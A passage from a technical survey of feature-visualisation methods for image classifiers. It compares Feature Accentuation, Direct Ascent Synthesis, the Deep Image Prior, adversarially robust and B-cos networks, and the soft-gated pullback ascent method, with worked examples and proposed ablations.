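Pierzchlewicz and colleagues wanted images that would excite real neurons in a macaque's visual cortex, and used a network only as a stand-in for those neurons. Plain ascent overfits to quirks of the stand-in, and the prior helps by suppressing them. A class visualisation is meant to show what a particular network computes, so it needs to show that network's quirks. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that added priors can obscure a model's biases.

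### Feature Accentuation

Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start from a photograph, as the pullback method does, but keep the ordinary gradient. Their run climbs

s_c(τ(x)) − λ · ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

where x₀ is the photograph, τ is a random crop with added noise, and h gives the responses of an early layer of the network. Each step averages over 16 random crops and applies the same crop to the photograph and the altered image. The run moves in Fourier coordinates with boosted low frequencies and usually takes 100 steps.

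The early-layer distance is unusual. Penalising the distance between pixels is a more obvious way to keep the image near the photograph, but Hamblin and colleagues argue that this leaves a faint pattern across the background. They compare two plain grey images with a striped image that alternates between the two greys. If the greys are 100 and 104 and each image has N pixels, the distance between the plain images is 4√N. The striped image differs from each plain image in only half of the pixels, so its distance from each is 4√(N/2), or about 2.8√N. It is therefore closer to each plain image than they are to each other, although a viewer would see it as the odd one out.

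Early layers of a network respond more as the viewer does, because many of their filters detect edges. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour gives zero on both plain images and ±4 on the stripes, so by that measure the plain images are identical and the stripes are far from both. With a pixel penalty, the run can raise the score by spreading a faint pattern over the whole image while adding little to the penalty, much as the tiny shifts in Goodfellow's linear example added up. An early-layer penalty is much larger for the same pattern.

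The difference images in the paper fit the argument. With a pixel penalty, the background has a visible texture, while with an early-layer penalty it changes smoothly and the larger changes fall on the relevant object. A late-layer penalty brought back hallucinated shapes, since late layers are insensitive to many visible changes. The useful range of λ differed between two networks but barely across 50 photographs, so an experimenter can set λ once per network rather than for each picture.

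The same weakness applies to the running case. GradientAscent limits the length of its steps in pixels, which does not discourage faint background patterns. Feature Accentuation shows that ordinary gradients from an ordinary network can yield recognisable class features if the run penalises those patterns. PullbackAscent is therefore one of at least two ways to get such features. If both methods produced the same neck at the same place on the same photograph, their agreement would be better evidence for a learned feature than either picture alone, because the methods have different biases.

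The coordinates and crops used in a run affect which features become visible, how large they are and how often they repeat, even though they don't contain pictures of any class. When Hamblin and colleagues used plain pixels as coordinates, the run drifted towards adversarial noise. When they used only small crops, tiny hallucinated features appeared everywhere, presumably because each crop is scored separately and the score rises when the target appears in all of them. These results make it hard to accept their conclusion that, without a generator or a specially trained network, the explanations are attributable exclusively to the model under study.

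Their main evidence for faithfulness comes from comparing the network's responses in every layer. They took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, accentuated each towards its own class, and correlated the network's responses to the accentuated images with its responses to other photographs of the same class. The accentuated images correlated with the photographs more strongly than the photographs did with one another. With λ at zero, the responses moved towards those for conventional visualisations, which correlate poorly with photographs. So the accentuated images don't seem to raise the class score through processing that photographs never trigger. But part of the similarity was there from the start, because every run began from a photograph of the right class and the penalty kept the early responses close to that photograph's.

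The test is also little help in judging a run that draws an ostrich on a church. Hamblin and colleagues pushed a photograph of an iguana towards the classes it suppressed most, including "school bus", which produced large visible changes. A viewer could wrongly infer that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. Hamblin and colleagues recommend fading out the parts of an accentuation that an attribution map marks as unimportant in the original photograph. Pullback pictures of ostriches in random photographs call for the same caution, because they can show what would raise the score but not what the network detected in the photograph.

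### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use no penalty and usually no starting photograph. They build the image as a sum of components at many resolutions:

x = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

P_r is an image of r × r pixels, with r running from 1 to 224, and resize enlarges it to full size. tanh keeps pixel values within range. The run adjusts all components at once. Its target is a text prompt rather than a class. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns images and texts into lists of 512 numbers, and the run increases the similarity between the image's list and the prompt's. Fort and Whitaker take 100 gradient steps, average over 32 shifted and noisy copies, and combine the gradients of three CLIP models.

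Four runs on a prompt about a volcanic eruption in Iceland all show a plume over a landscape. Fort and Whitaker claim that models trained only to tell images apart contain rich generative knowledge, and that adversarial noise appears when the search does not account for the structure of natural images. They think the noise and the natural image both match the prompt, and that the resolutions steer the run towards the natural image.

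The argument for the claim is that a stack of empty grids doesn't contain a volcano, so the plume must come from CLIP. This is an advantage over a diffusion prior, where the plume could come from either CLIP or the diffusion model.

The stack still biases the image towards smooth changes, as a strip of eight pixels shows. The strip is the sum of four components with 1, 2, 4 and 8 values, and each value in a component covers an equal share of the pixels. If the gradient is +1 at every pixel, the finest component moves each pixel by 1. Each value in the next component covers two pixels, so its gradient is 2 and it moves both pixels by 2. The two coarsest components add 4 and 8, for a total of 15. If the gradient instead alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, it cancels within every coarser value, so only the finest component changes, and each pixel moves by 1. The smooth change is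 15 times as large, although both gradients are equally strong at each pixel. For an 8 × 8 image, the ratio is 85.

The same reasoning applies to Fort and Whitaker's finding that their images have a power spectrum falling as 1/f², as natural images do. They take this as a sign that the resolutions guide the run to valid images. If the stack includes every whole-number size up to 224, the multiplier for a wave that crosses the image f times falls roughly as 1/f. Power scales with the square of the multiplier, so it falls roughly as 1/f². By this estimate, which ignores the tanh and the later steps, a gradient of random noise would already produce about the right spectrum, so the spectrum is not evidence of what CLIP has learned.

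An ablation figure in Fort and Whitaker's paper adds the ingredients in stages. Ascent on pixels alone gives adversarial patterns. Adding shifts, noise and three models gives some structure but not a coherent image, and adding multiple resolutions then gives a natural picture. They also report that neither the random shifts and noise nor the resolutions suffice alone. They admit that they lack a full theory of why the method avoids adversarial solutions, and that it worked particularly badly with some CLIP models for no obvious reason. Those failures need explaining if all such models contain generative knowledge.

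Many runs also include extra prompts. One of them, "Optical Character Recognition", has a negative weight because the words of the prompt otherwise tend to appear in the image. Those words are probably a faithful result, since CLIP responds to text in pictures. Removing them makes the image more human-aligned but hides part of what the model uses.

### Preferences that come from the architecture

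A stack of grids already biases a run without any penalty. A convolutional network can do so more strongly, even with random weights. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, took an image-generating network f with about two million random weights θ and a fixed block of noise z as its input. They then adjusted the weights until the output matched one given image x₀, by minimising

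‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²

The network had seen only the image it was reproducing. Given enough steps, it could reproduce almost any image, even noise, but it took far fewer steps to reproduce a natural photograph than noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. When the photograph was damaged by JPEG compression, the output after 2,400 steps had most of the content and little of the damage, but by 50,000 steps the network had reproduced the damage too.

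The preference thus depends on stopping early. It arises partly because such networks tend to produce smooth outputs from random inputs, as *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019) notes. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) proves, for a simplified network, that gradient descent with early stopping removes noise from natural-looking images. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) calls the precise reason for the advantage over simpler priors difficult to pinpoint.

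Ulyanov and colleagues also used the untrained network in place of total variation when they reconstructed images from the inner layers of AlexNet. They got far more natural-looking reconstructions, and they point out that the method avoids biases learned from other images. But the network's architecture still biases the result. When they filled holes in images, deeper networks did better and networks with shortcut connections between layers did much worse.

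Any picture made by a backward pass through a classifier could get some of its smoothness from the pass itself, which runs from the class score through convolutions to pixels, much like an image generator. This can't by itself explain the gap between PullbackAscent and GradientAscent, because both use the same convolutions. But hard gates may disrupt the smoothness that the convolutions would otherwise give, while softened gates may preserve it. Pictures made with softened gates would then look more natural without being more faithful.

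### What "minimal regularisation" should mean

Papers mean different things by phrases such as "no regularisation" and "minimal priors". Satkiewicz stresses that his runs have no regularisation, meaning no penalty or filter. Fel and colleagues aim for minimal priors, meaning no learned generator, but their method fixes the spectrum of every image. Regularisation can usefully be called minimal if the experimenter has listed every preference in the run and removing any item still on the list makes the target's features disappear.

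Minimal in this sense doesn't mean weak. A diffusion prior could be the only item on a list and still draw most of the picture. So the list should also note which items carry information from other images. For PullbackAscent it would look like this:

| Preference | In the pullback runs | How to remove or vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | An ImageNet photograph | Start from plain grey or from noise |
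| Backward rule | Softened gates | Restore hard gates, which gives GradientAscent |
| Coordinates | Pixels | Nothing to remove |
| Augmentation | None | Nothing to remove |
| Step length | 20, whatever the size of the gradient | Use shorter steps |
| Early stopping | 5 or 10 steps | Continue until the features stop changing |
| Clipping | At the end, or after every step in the demonstration | Run without it and clip only for display |
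| Limit on total change | Length 100, in the demonstration only | Remove it |
| Choice of settings | Partly by how the pictures looked | Choose on some photographs, report on others |

Apart from the starting image, none of these items brings photographs into the run, so by that standard the method is far less regularised than VITAL or a diffusion prior. Testing whether it is minimal requires runs that remove the remaining items. The comparison with GradientAscent covers the backward rule, and the published sweeps vary the step length and the number of steps. Of the items left, the starting image deserves the most attention, because a photograph already provides edges, shading and a plausible layout to which the run can add a neck.

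### Removing one preference at a time

An ablation repeats the full run with one component removed and everything else fixed, including photographs, target classes and random seeds. If the ostrich's neck still appears without augmentation, augmentation didn't produce it. If the neck disappears, augmentation was necessary, though it may only have revealed something the network had learned.

Removing a smoothing regulariser often changes how far the picture moves from the starting image and how much the class score rises. The pictures with and without it can then differ merely because one is fainter. A fairer comparison uses pictures at the same distance from the starting image and reports both class scores.

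Removing one item at a time can also miss overlaps. Blurring and random shifts both smooth the result, so dropping either may change little while the other remains. Adding each item alone to a bare run as well helps reveal these overlaps. For six items, this takes fourteen runs (the full one, the bare one, six removals and six additions), whereas testing every combination would take 64.

The most useful test of the pullback method would be to add the Fourier method's low-frequency weighting to GradientAscent, the method it is compared with, and keep the steps at length 20. If five such steps produced equally clear necks and beaks, smoothing would be enough to explain the advantage of pullbacks. If they produced only soft blobs, the softened gates would have to be doing something more specific than smoothing.

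### Running the regulariser without the class

An ablation removes the prior but keeps the class score, whereas a prior-only control does the reverse, most simply by setting the weight of the class score to zero. For most regularisers, one can predict the outcome of this control from the update rule.

| Rule | Photographs it draws on | What remains without the class score |
|---|---|---|
| L2 decay | None | The starting image, fading to grey |
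| Blurring or total variation | None | The starting image, losing detail |
| Random shifts and scalings | None | The starting image, unchanged |
| Fourier or multi-resolution coordinates | None | The starting image, unchanged |
| MACO | The average spectrum of many | Cloud-like texture, if the phases start random |
| Early-layer penalty | The starting photograph | That photograph |
| VITAL | 50 of the target class | The class, as before |
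| Diffusion prior | Its training set | A realistic picture of something |

The last two rows show why a recognisable image is weak evidence of faithfulness when the prior is strong. A diffusion model draws something recognisable with or without a classifier guiding it, so only the match with the target class is informative. VITAL has no class score to switch off, since the choice of photographs sets the class. A better control for VITAL is to keep the photographs and replace the network's weights with random ones. This test also works for other methods.

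Rules that act only through the gradient do nothing when the score is switched off, so testing them requires a random objective. One version replaces the gradient at each step with noise of the same length and passes it through the same coordinates, filters and clipping. Any structure in the resulting image comes from the rules or the starting image. For Direct Ascent Synthesis, one could replace the 512 numbers that encode the prompt with random ones. If the result still looked like a landscape, the landscape would be due to CLIP's general tendencies and the resolutions used, and the prompt would have added only the volcano.

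PullbackAscent needs a random objective too, because without a class score it has nothing to carry back. An experimenter can give the thousand outputs random weights and run the usual five steps on that combination. Eyes and beaks that appear under random weights can't be evidence about "ostrich" in particular, though they could still be learned features that many classes share. Features that appear in the ostrich pictures but not in the random ones are the part that depends on the class.

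## Using a network whose gradients already look like objects

Instead of regularising the ascent run, one can use a network that was trained or built differently. On some such networks, a plain run with no penalty, filter or generator produces recognisable objects. These networks have what researchers call perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the input gradients for a class look like parts of an object from that class. The best-known way to get these gradients is adversarial training, which began as a defence against adversarial perturbations.

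### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst nearby version of each training image:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here y is the correct class of image x, δ is a change to the pixels, and ε is the budget, the largest change allowed. Training approximates the inner maximum with a short gradient ascent on the pixels, for instance seven steps, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. It therefore repeatedly runs the kind of ascent used for visualisation, and weakens whatever in the network let an invisible change raise the loss.

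*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) uses an invented dataset to explain why adversarial training discourages reliance on scattered pixel patterns. Each image belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong pixel equals the class 95% of the time. Many weak pixels have a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero for one class and slightly below it for the other. If there are 10,000 weak pixels with averages of ±0.03, their mean across an image has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses this mean is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who may shift every pixel by 0.06 can move the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The same shift can't flip the sign of the strong pixel, so a classifier that uses only that pixel remains 95% accurate.

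For a linear classifier, the attacker lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight therefore lets the attacker subtract 0.06 from the score, but it adds only 0.03 on average if it is on a weak pixel, compared with 0.9 on the strong pixel. Adversarial training drops the weak pixels even though together they predict the class better. Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in linear classifiers for handwritten 5s and 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the class, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain correlation.

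That argument assumes a separate limit for each pixel. For most of the networks below, the limit was on the total length of the change, which alters the result for the invented dataset. Cancelling the weak pixels takes a length of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3, but cancelling the strong one takes only 1. A length limit penalises any direction along which the classes lie close together, whether or not that direction is scattered. Ordinary ImageNet networks depend heavily on such directions. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, report that changes of length 3, about 2 grey levels per colour value, cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 0.13%.

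### What plain ascent draws on a robust network

Tsipras and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a budget of length 1 on a reduced ImageNet that groups some classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "insect". The network's gradients followed the edges of objects, with no processing except scaling and clipping for display. They then changed photographs to raise the loss, allowing a total change of 40. The results often looked like members of another class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network gave noisy versions of the photograph. They describe the gradient comparison as exploratory.

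Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this into an image generator. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet with a budget of 3, then took 60 steps of length 1 to increase the log-probability of a chosen class, staying within a distance of 40. The images are varied and recognisable, and they picked the printed examples at random.

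Their numerical results are mixed. The robust network's images had an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading trained generator at the time. This score is high when a second classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. The robust network's images did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. This measure compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues give a sensible reason to discount the Inception Score result: the images are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too.

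The starting images also helped. Santurkar and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution fitted to quarter-resolution photographs of the target class, so each run began with a blurred version of the class's typical colours and layout. This is a prior taken from photographs, though a far weaker one than VITAL's. It can't fully explain the results, because runs that started from photographs of other classes also produced the target.

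Santurkar and colleagues also trained a robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras, this time with a separate limit for each pixel. Ascent from a zebra towards "horse" didn't produce a plausible horse, and the classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky. This failure is more useful for judging faithfulness because the picture may have correctly shown a shortcut the classifier had learned. If so, robust training had not forced the classifier to use the object.

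Engstrom and colleagues used gradient ascent on pixels to raise one number at a time in the 'representation', the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the class scores. They took 200 steps of length 1 and used no regulariser. In a robust ResNet-50, raising each number produced the same kind of visible feature from different photographs and from noise. In ordinary networks, it produced patterns with no obvious meaning. The robust network's features also appeared in the unaltered test photographs that gave the highest values for the same number. These photographs are better evidence of faithfulness than the generated pictures alone, because they never went through the ascent.

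Engstrom and colleagues also tried to match representations. With an ordinary network, one can alter a photograph until its representation nearly equals that of a completely different photograph, while hardly changing its appearance. With the robust network, the altered image came to resemble the second photograph. They conclude that their visualisations depend only on the model and add no further bias. That is fair for the pixel optimisation, but they also describe robust training as a prior on what the network learns. The preference for human-like features is now in the weights instead of the optimisation, so it affects the network's answers.

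### Robustness from noise

Adversarial training isn't essential. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over noisy copies of the image:

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + noise), with noise of standard deviation σ

They took a ResNet-50 already trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, set σ to 0.5, and ran 300 steps of length 0.7 within a distance of 40, averaging 20 noisy gradients at each step. The target class appeared, though sometimes in pieces. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. The pictures tended to show a single object when σ was 1, and scattered features when it was 0.25. Maximising the class score gave better pictures than maximising the log-probability.

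Averaging gradients over 20 noisy copies per step, instead of using one, made the pictures only slightly more developed. Even with one copy per step, a run of 300 steps averages over many noise samples, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of training on noisy images. Repeating the run on an ordinary ResNet-50, with the same noise in the gradients, would separate them.

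Kaur and colleagues also ran plain ascent on an ordinary network, with 300 steps of length 2.8 inside the same limit, and got what looked like added noise. GradientAscent takes five steps of length 20 on pixels that run from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to length 10 on the 0-to-1 scale that Kaur and colleagues use. Their result partly addresses the concern that GradientAscent's steps are too long, because ordinary gradients still seem to produce noise when the steps are shorter and more numerous.

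The table puts the runs on one scale, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and assumes images of 224 × 224 pixels. Five PullbackAscent steps of length 20 can move an image a distance of up to 100 when pixel values range from −1 to 1. The table lists this as 50 because its pixel range is half as wide.

| Run | Network | Steps | Greatest change, pixels from 0 to 1 | Root mean square, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
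| New images from a class-like start | Adversarially trained | 60 | 40 | 26 |
| Single features of the representation | Adversarially trained | 200 | 200 | 131 |
| Photographs pushed to a class | Trained on noise | 300 | 40 | 26 |
| PullbackAscent, steps of length 20 on pixels from −1 to 1 | Ordinary | 5 | 50 (100 before conversion) | 33 |

PullbackAscent takes far fewer steps than the robust runs, but its maximum possible change is 50, compared with 40 in two of those three runs. Its novelty is that it works on an ordinary network.

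### Why robust gradients stay among natural images

Most arrangements of pixels look like static. Natural images occupy a small region, often called a manifold, and only some small changes to a photograph produce another natural image. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) use this to explain why the gradients of robust networks look like objects. They split every small change to an image into a part that stays on the manifold and a part that leaves it, and they call a network off-manifold robust if the second part has little effect on its output.

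For small random noise, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 off it, the off-manifold part accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of both quantities. So a network is insensitive to off-manifold noise if and only if its gradients lie close to the manifold.

This equivalence is almost a restatement. We still need to explain why training produces such networks, since the usual methods penalise sensitivity equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss favours keeping sensitivity along the manifold. A network needs some of that sensitivity to tell photographs apart, but it can ignore off-manifold directions without increasing its loss on them. A growing penalty should therefore remove off-manifold sensitivity first, and should lower accuracy only when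 it starts to reduce sensitivity along the manifold.

They tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and estimated the manifold with an auto-encoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds images). The less robust networks reacted more to noise off the manifold than to noise along it. As robust training got stronger, at first only the reaction to off-manifold noise fell. Past a certain strength, the reaction to noise along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths, measured by how closely they matched the direction in which a diffusion model would move the image to make it more typical.

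The result held for three kinds of robust training, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one method. Srinivas and colleagues admit that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives some theoretical support for the noise-trained case by deriving a term in the training loss that concerns gradient alignment.

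A natural-looking gradient should also favour the object over irrelevant content. To test this, Srinivas and colleagues added an uninformative letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. Both the ordinary and the robust network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network. The masking test DiffROAR checks the same thing on photographs.

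### Building alignment into the network

B-cos networks change the architecture instead of the training images. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces each linear unit, which computes w · x, with

f(x) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (ŵ · x)

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and the cosine is 1 when the weights point the same way as the input. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, a cosine of 0.5 gives an output of 0.25, and a cosine of 0.1 gives only 0.01. A unit can't produce a large output from a faint match, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the inputs.

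The whole network then computes W(x)x with no bias terms. The row of W(x) for a class is that class's pullback, and one can display it for a single photograph without gradient ascent. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) describes such explanations as faithful to the model.

Multiplying the displayed weights W(x) by the pixels gives exactly the class score, but the weights don't fully describe how the score would change, because W(x) changes with the image. For example, a unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6, so its displayed weights are (0.6, 0) and the second pixel seems irrelevant. But brightening that pixel lowers the output, with a gradient of −0.29, because it turns the input away from the weights.

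Training such a network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya, Rao and colleagues convert an existing one in *B-cosification* (2024). They first rewrite it without changing what it computes. They add an inverted copy of each colour channel, halve the first layer's weights, and copy the halved weights to the new channels with the sign reversed. The network keeps its ReLUs and is now a B-cos network with B = 1 and bias terms. They then remove the biases, raise B to 2 and fine-tune the weights to recover the lost performance.

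Conversion reached the same accuracy as training a B-cos network from scratch, but 4.7 times faster for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 9.0 times faster for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Arya and colleagues report that converted networks are often more accurate than both the originals and B-cos networks trained from scratch. In one trial, a converted ResNet-18 reached 71.1% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50, a larger network, reached 57.90%, so alignment by conversion seems to lose much less accuracy than adversarial training.

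### Which network the picture describes

A faithful picture of a robust network describes only that network. On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of test photographs correctly and the robust one 57.90%. So the ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong on at least 18% of the photographs, and a picture from the robust network can't explain the ordinary network's answers there.

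The accuracy gap can be smaller than this. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, adversarially trained with small perturbations, which keeps its accuracy high and still has structured gradients. Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network both more accurate and more robust by adding an attention module and a penalty on differences between its responses to clean and attacked images. But even a robust network that matches an ordinary one in accuracy may classify images for different reasons. A B-cos conversion starts from the original weights but changes them, so its explanations also describe a new network. Deploying the robust or converted network and explaining that one avoids the problem, but this isn't an option for someone who has to explain an ordinary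 network already in use.

Whether we can learn about ordinary networks from a robust network's pictures depends on why ordinary gradients look like noise. Ordinary networks may lack human-aligned features, and robust training may create them. Or ordinary networks may already have such features, but sensitivities that play no part in classifying photographs obscure them in the gradient.

The loss of accuracy favours the first reading. In the invented dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the scattered pattern is the best evidence available, and a classifier that ignores it loses accuracy. If ImageNet is similar, the noise in an ordinary gradient is part of what the network uses. But robust training may also reduce accuracy for other reasons, such as being harder to optimise, so the 18-point gap isn't decisive.

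The off-manifold account explains how the second reading could be true. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.5 in every photograph. A linear classifier can give that pixel any weight, because the weight adds the same constant to every photograph's score. If the weight is large, gradient ascent will change the pixel even though it doesn't help tell photographs apart. Much of the noise could arise this way, and the CIFAR-10 networks that lost off-manifold sensitivity before they lost accuracy suggest that some of it does.

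The B-cosification results also fit the second reading, but don't prove it. The displayed weights of the ordinary networks were hard to interpret before fine-tuning, but resembled those of a B-cos network after one epoch (a single pass through the training photographs). Arya and colleagues suggest that conventional networks may be closer to interpretable ones than people had thought. But one epoch on ImageNet covers over a million photographs, which may be enough to change which features the network relies on, and raising B alone changes the displayed weights. Showing the weights with B at 2 before any fine-tuning would help separate these effects.

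The two readings disagree about whether the scattered patterns that raise the "ostrich" score are slightly stronger in unaltered photographs of ostriches than in other photographs. This can be measured, and the answer may well differ from pattern to pattern. If the patterns are stronger, the network can use them to recognise ostriches, and removing them from the picture hides part of how it does so. Satkiewicz and colleagues take the second reading, claiming that ordinary pretrained networks already have the aligned features and that a different backward pass is enough to show them.

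## Changing the backward pass of an ordinary network

The pullback method changes only a network's backward pass, the rule that carries a class score back to the pixels, so the scores themselves stay the same. Satkiewicz and colleagues derive the new rule from an argument about linear maps. A two-unit network is enough to show both what the rule adds and where the argument is weak.

### Carrying a class score back to the pixels

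At a given image, the network acts as a matrix W(x) with one row for each class and one column for each colour value. To pick out a score, take a list u with one number per class, such as 1 for "ostrich" and 0 for everything else. Then

s_u(x) = u · W(x)x = (W(x)ᵀu) · x

where ᵀ exchanges rows and columns. The list W(x)ᵀu is the pullback. It has one weight per colour value, and multiplying each weight by its colour value and adding up the products gives back the score. To compute it, one starts from u at the output and multiplies by the transpose of each layer's matrix, from the last layer to the first. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for gradients, goes through the layers in the same order.

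Satkiewicz and colleagues treat biases as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. That input is not a pixel, so the weights shown in the image account for all of the score except the biases' contribution.

The gradient also includes the effect of a pixel on W(x) itself. ReLU has no such effect, because a gate stays constant until it flips. Max-pooling passes on only the largest number in a small window, so it has no such effect either as long as the same position stays largest. The plain pullback is therefore the gradient on ResNet50 and VGG11, but not on PVT, where pixels do affect W(x) through three kinds of layer.

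GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, computes z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The pullback treats Φ(z) as a fixed gate. At z = −1 the gate is 0.16, but the derivative of GELU is −0.08, so the pullback and the gradient through this unit have opposite signs. The derivative is negative because the curve dips slightly below zero before it rises.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so it turns both (3, −3) and (6, −6) into (1, −1). For the input (3, −3), the pullback holds the standard deviation at 3, which wrongly implies that doubling the input would double the output.

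Attention gives each position in the image a weighted average of values from all positions, and the network computes the weights from the image. Suppose two positions have values 5 and 1 and equal weights, so the output is 3. If a change to the image shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the output rises to 3.4 although neither value has changed. The gradient includes this effect, but the pullback omits it because the pullback sends its signal back through the values only.

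Leaving these terms out makes sense when dividing up the score of one fixed image. It is harder to justify for an ascent run, because each change to the image must be chosen using an estimate of how the score will respond.

### Softening the gates

Satkiewicz and colleagues consider the plain pullback too noisy, since hard gates switch weak features on and off erratically. In the backward pass only, they replace the ReLU gate with

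gate = Φ(z/τ)

where z is the pre-activation, the number that arrives at the ReLU, and τ is a temperature that sets how gradual the switch is. The result is the soft pullback.

Suppose a network has two inputs and the score s = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), where x₁ is the amount of neck in an image and x₂ is the amount of beak. The pre-activations are the inputs themselves, so on the image (2, −0.3) the neck gate is open, the beak gate is barely shut, and the gradient is (1, 0). With τ = 0.6, the gates become Φ(2/0.6) ≈ 1.00 and Φ(−0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.31, and the soft pullback is (1.00, 0.31). It includes some beak because the beak pre-activation is only slightly below zero.

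| τ | Neck gate | Beak gate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard ReLU gate | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

As the temperature τ grows, every gate approaches 0.5 and the direction stops depending on the image. The *Excitation Pullbacks* page describes a very high temperature as linearising the model. Each class then has a single template, as in the linear classifier whose horse template has two heads. At a moderate temperature, the soft pullback lies between this template and the gradient, so some of what appears in it could be the same on every photograph. Running PullbackAscent with every ReLU gate at 0.5 would show how much is the same.

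A similar change applies to max-pooling. Ordinary backpropagation sends the whole signal to the largest number in the window, whereas the soft rule divides it in proportion to exp(z/τ). If a window contains 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, a temperature τ of 0.3 gives the four positions 55%, 39%, 4% and 2% of the signal.

These rules changed a little between versions. In 2025 the gate was the logistic function of z/0.3, which is slightly steeper and gives 0.27 for the beak. The old pooling rule also differentiated through the shares, so an input could receive a negative share of the signal. In the window above, the 0.2 would have received about −5%.

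In the two-unit network, the hard pullback reproduces the score exactly, since 1 × 2 + 0 × (−0.3) = 2, but the soft pullback gives 1.00 × 2 + 0.31 × (−0.3) ≈ 1.91. On a real network such gaps could change which class scores highest, as Satkiewicz acknowledged in 2025. It would be easy to count how often the class with the highest softened sum is the class the network chooses. Frequent disagreement would mean that the pictures describe a somewhat different classifier.

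### The ascent run and its pictures

PullbackAscent uses the soft pullback in the fixed-length ascent rule described earlier. By default, it takes K = 5 steps of length 20, with temperatures of 0.6 for ReLU and 0.3 for max-pooling. Each step starts with a new forward pass because the soft gates depend on the pre-activations at the current image. GradientAscent follows the same procedure with ordinary gradients.

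On the two-unit network, with steps of length 1, GradientAscent goes from (2, −0.3) to (3, −0.3) and then (4, −0.3). It can never add beak because the beak gate stays shut. PullbackAscent goes to (2.96, −0.01) and then (3.85, 0.44). By the second step it has opened the beak gate, and its score is 4.29, compared with 4.00 for GradientAscent. This is the best case for the method, because it finds a feature that the network uses but that does not appear in the gradient at the starting image.

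Satkiewicz and colleagues print matched panels for VGG11 with the default settings, PullbackAscent above and GradientAscent below. For PVT they use ten steps to bring out the visual structure. The 2025 version has matched grids for ResNet50, showing photographs of a tench, a cassette player, a church, a garbage truck and a golf ball, each pushed towards all five of those classes and towards "ostrich". Features of the target class are visible in every column of the pullback grids but much harder to make out in the gradient grids. Further sets show photographs pushed towards "mosque", "mud turtle" and "sidewinder" (a snake) on all three networks, but only with PullbackAscent.

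One of the ResNet50 figures avoids some of the weaknesses of side-by-side panels. It shows pullbacks for four classes, all computed from a single image that contains an object of each. In each pullback, the strongest pixels fall on the object of the chosen class. Since the image and the backward rule are the same in all four cases, the difference must depend on the class. However, the figure shows only *where* the relevant pixels lie, while an accentuation is also meant to show *what* the network associates with the class.

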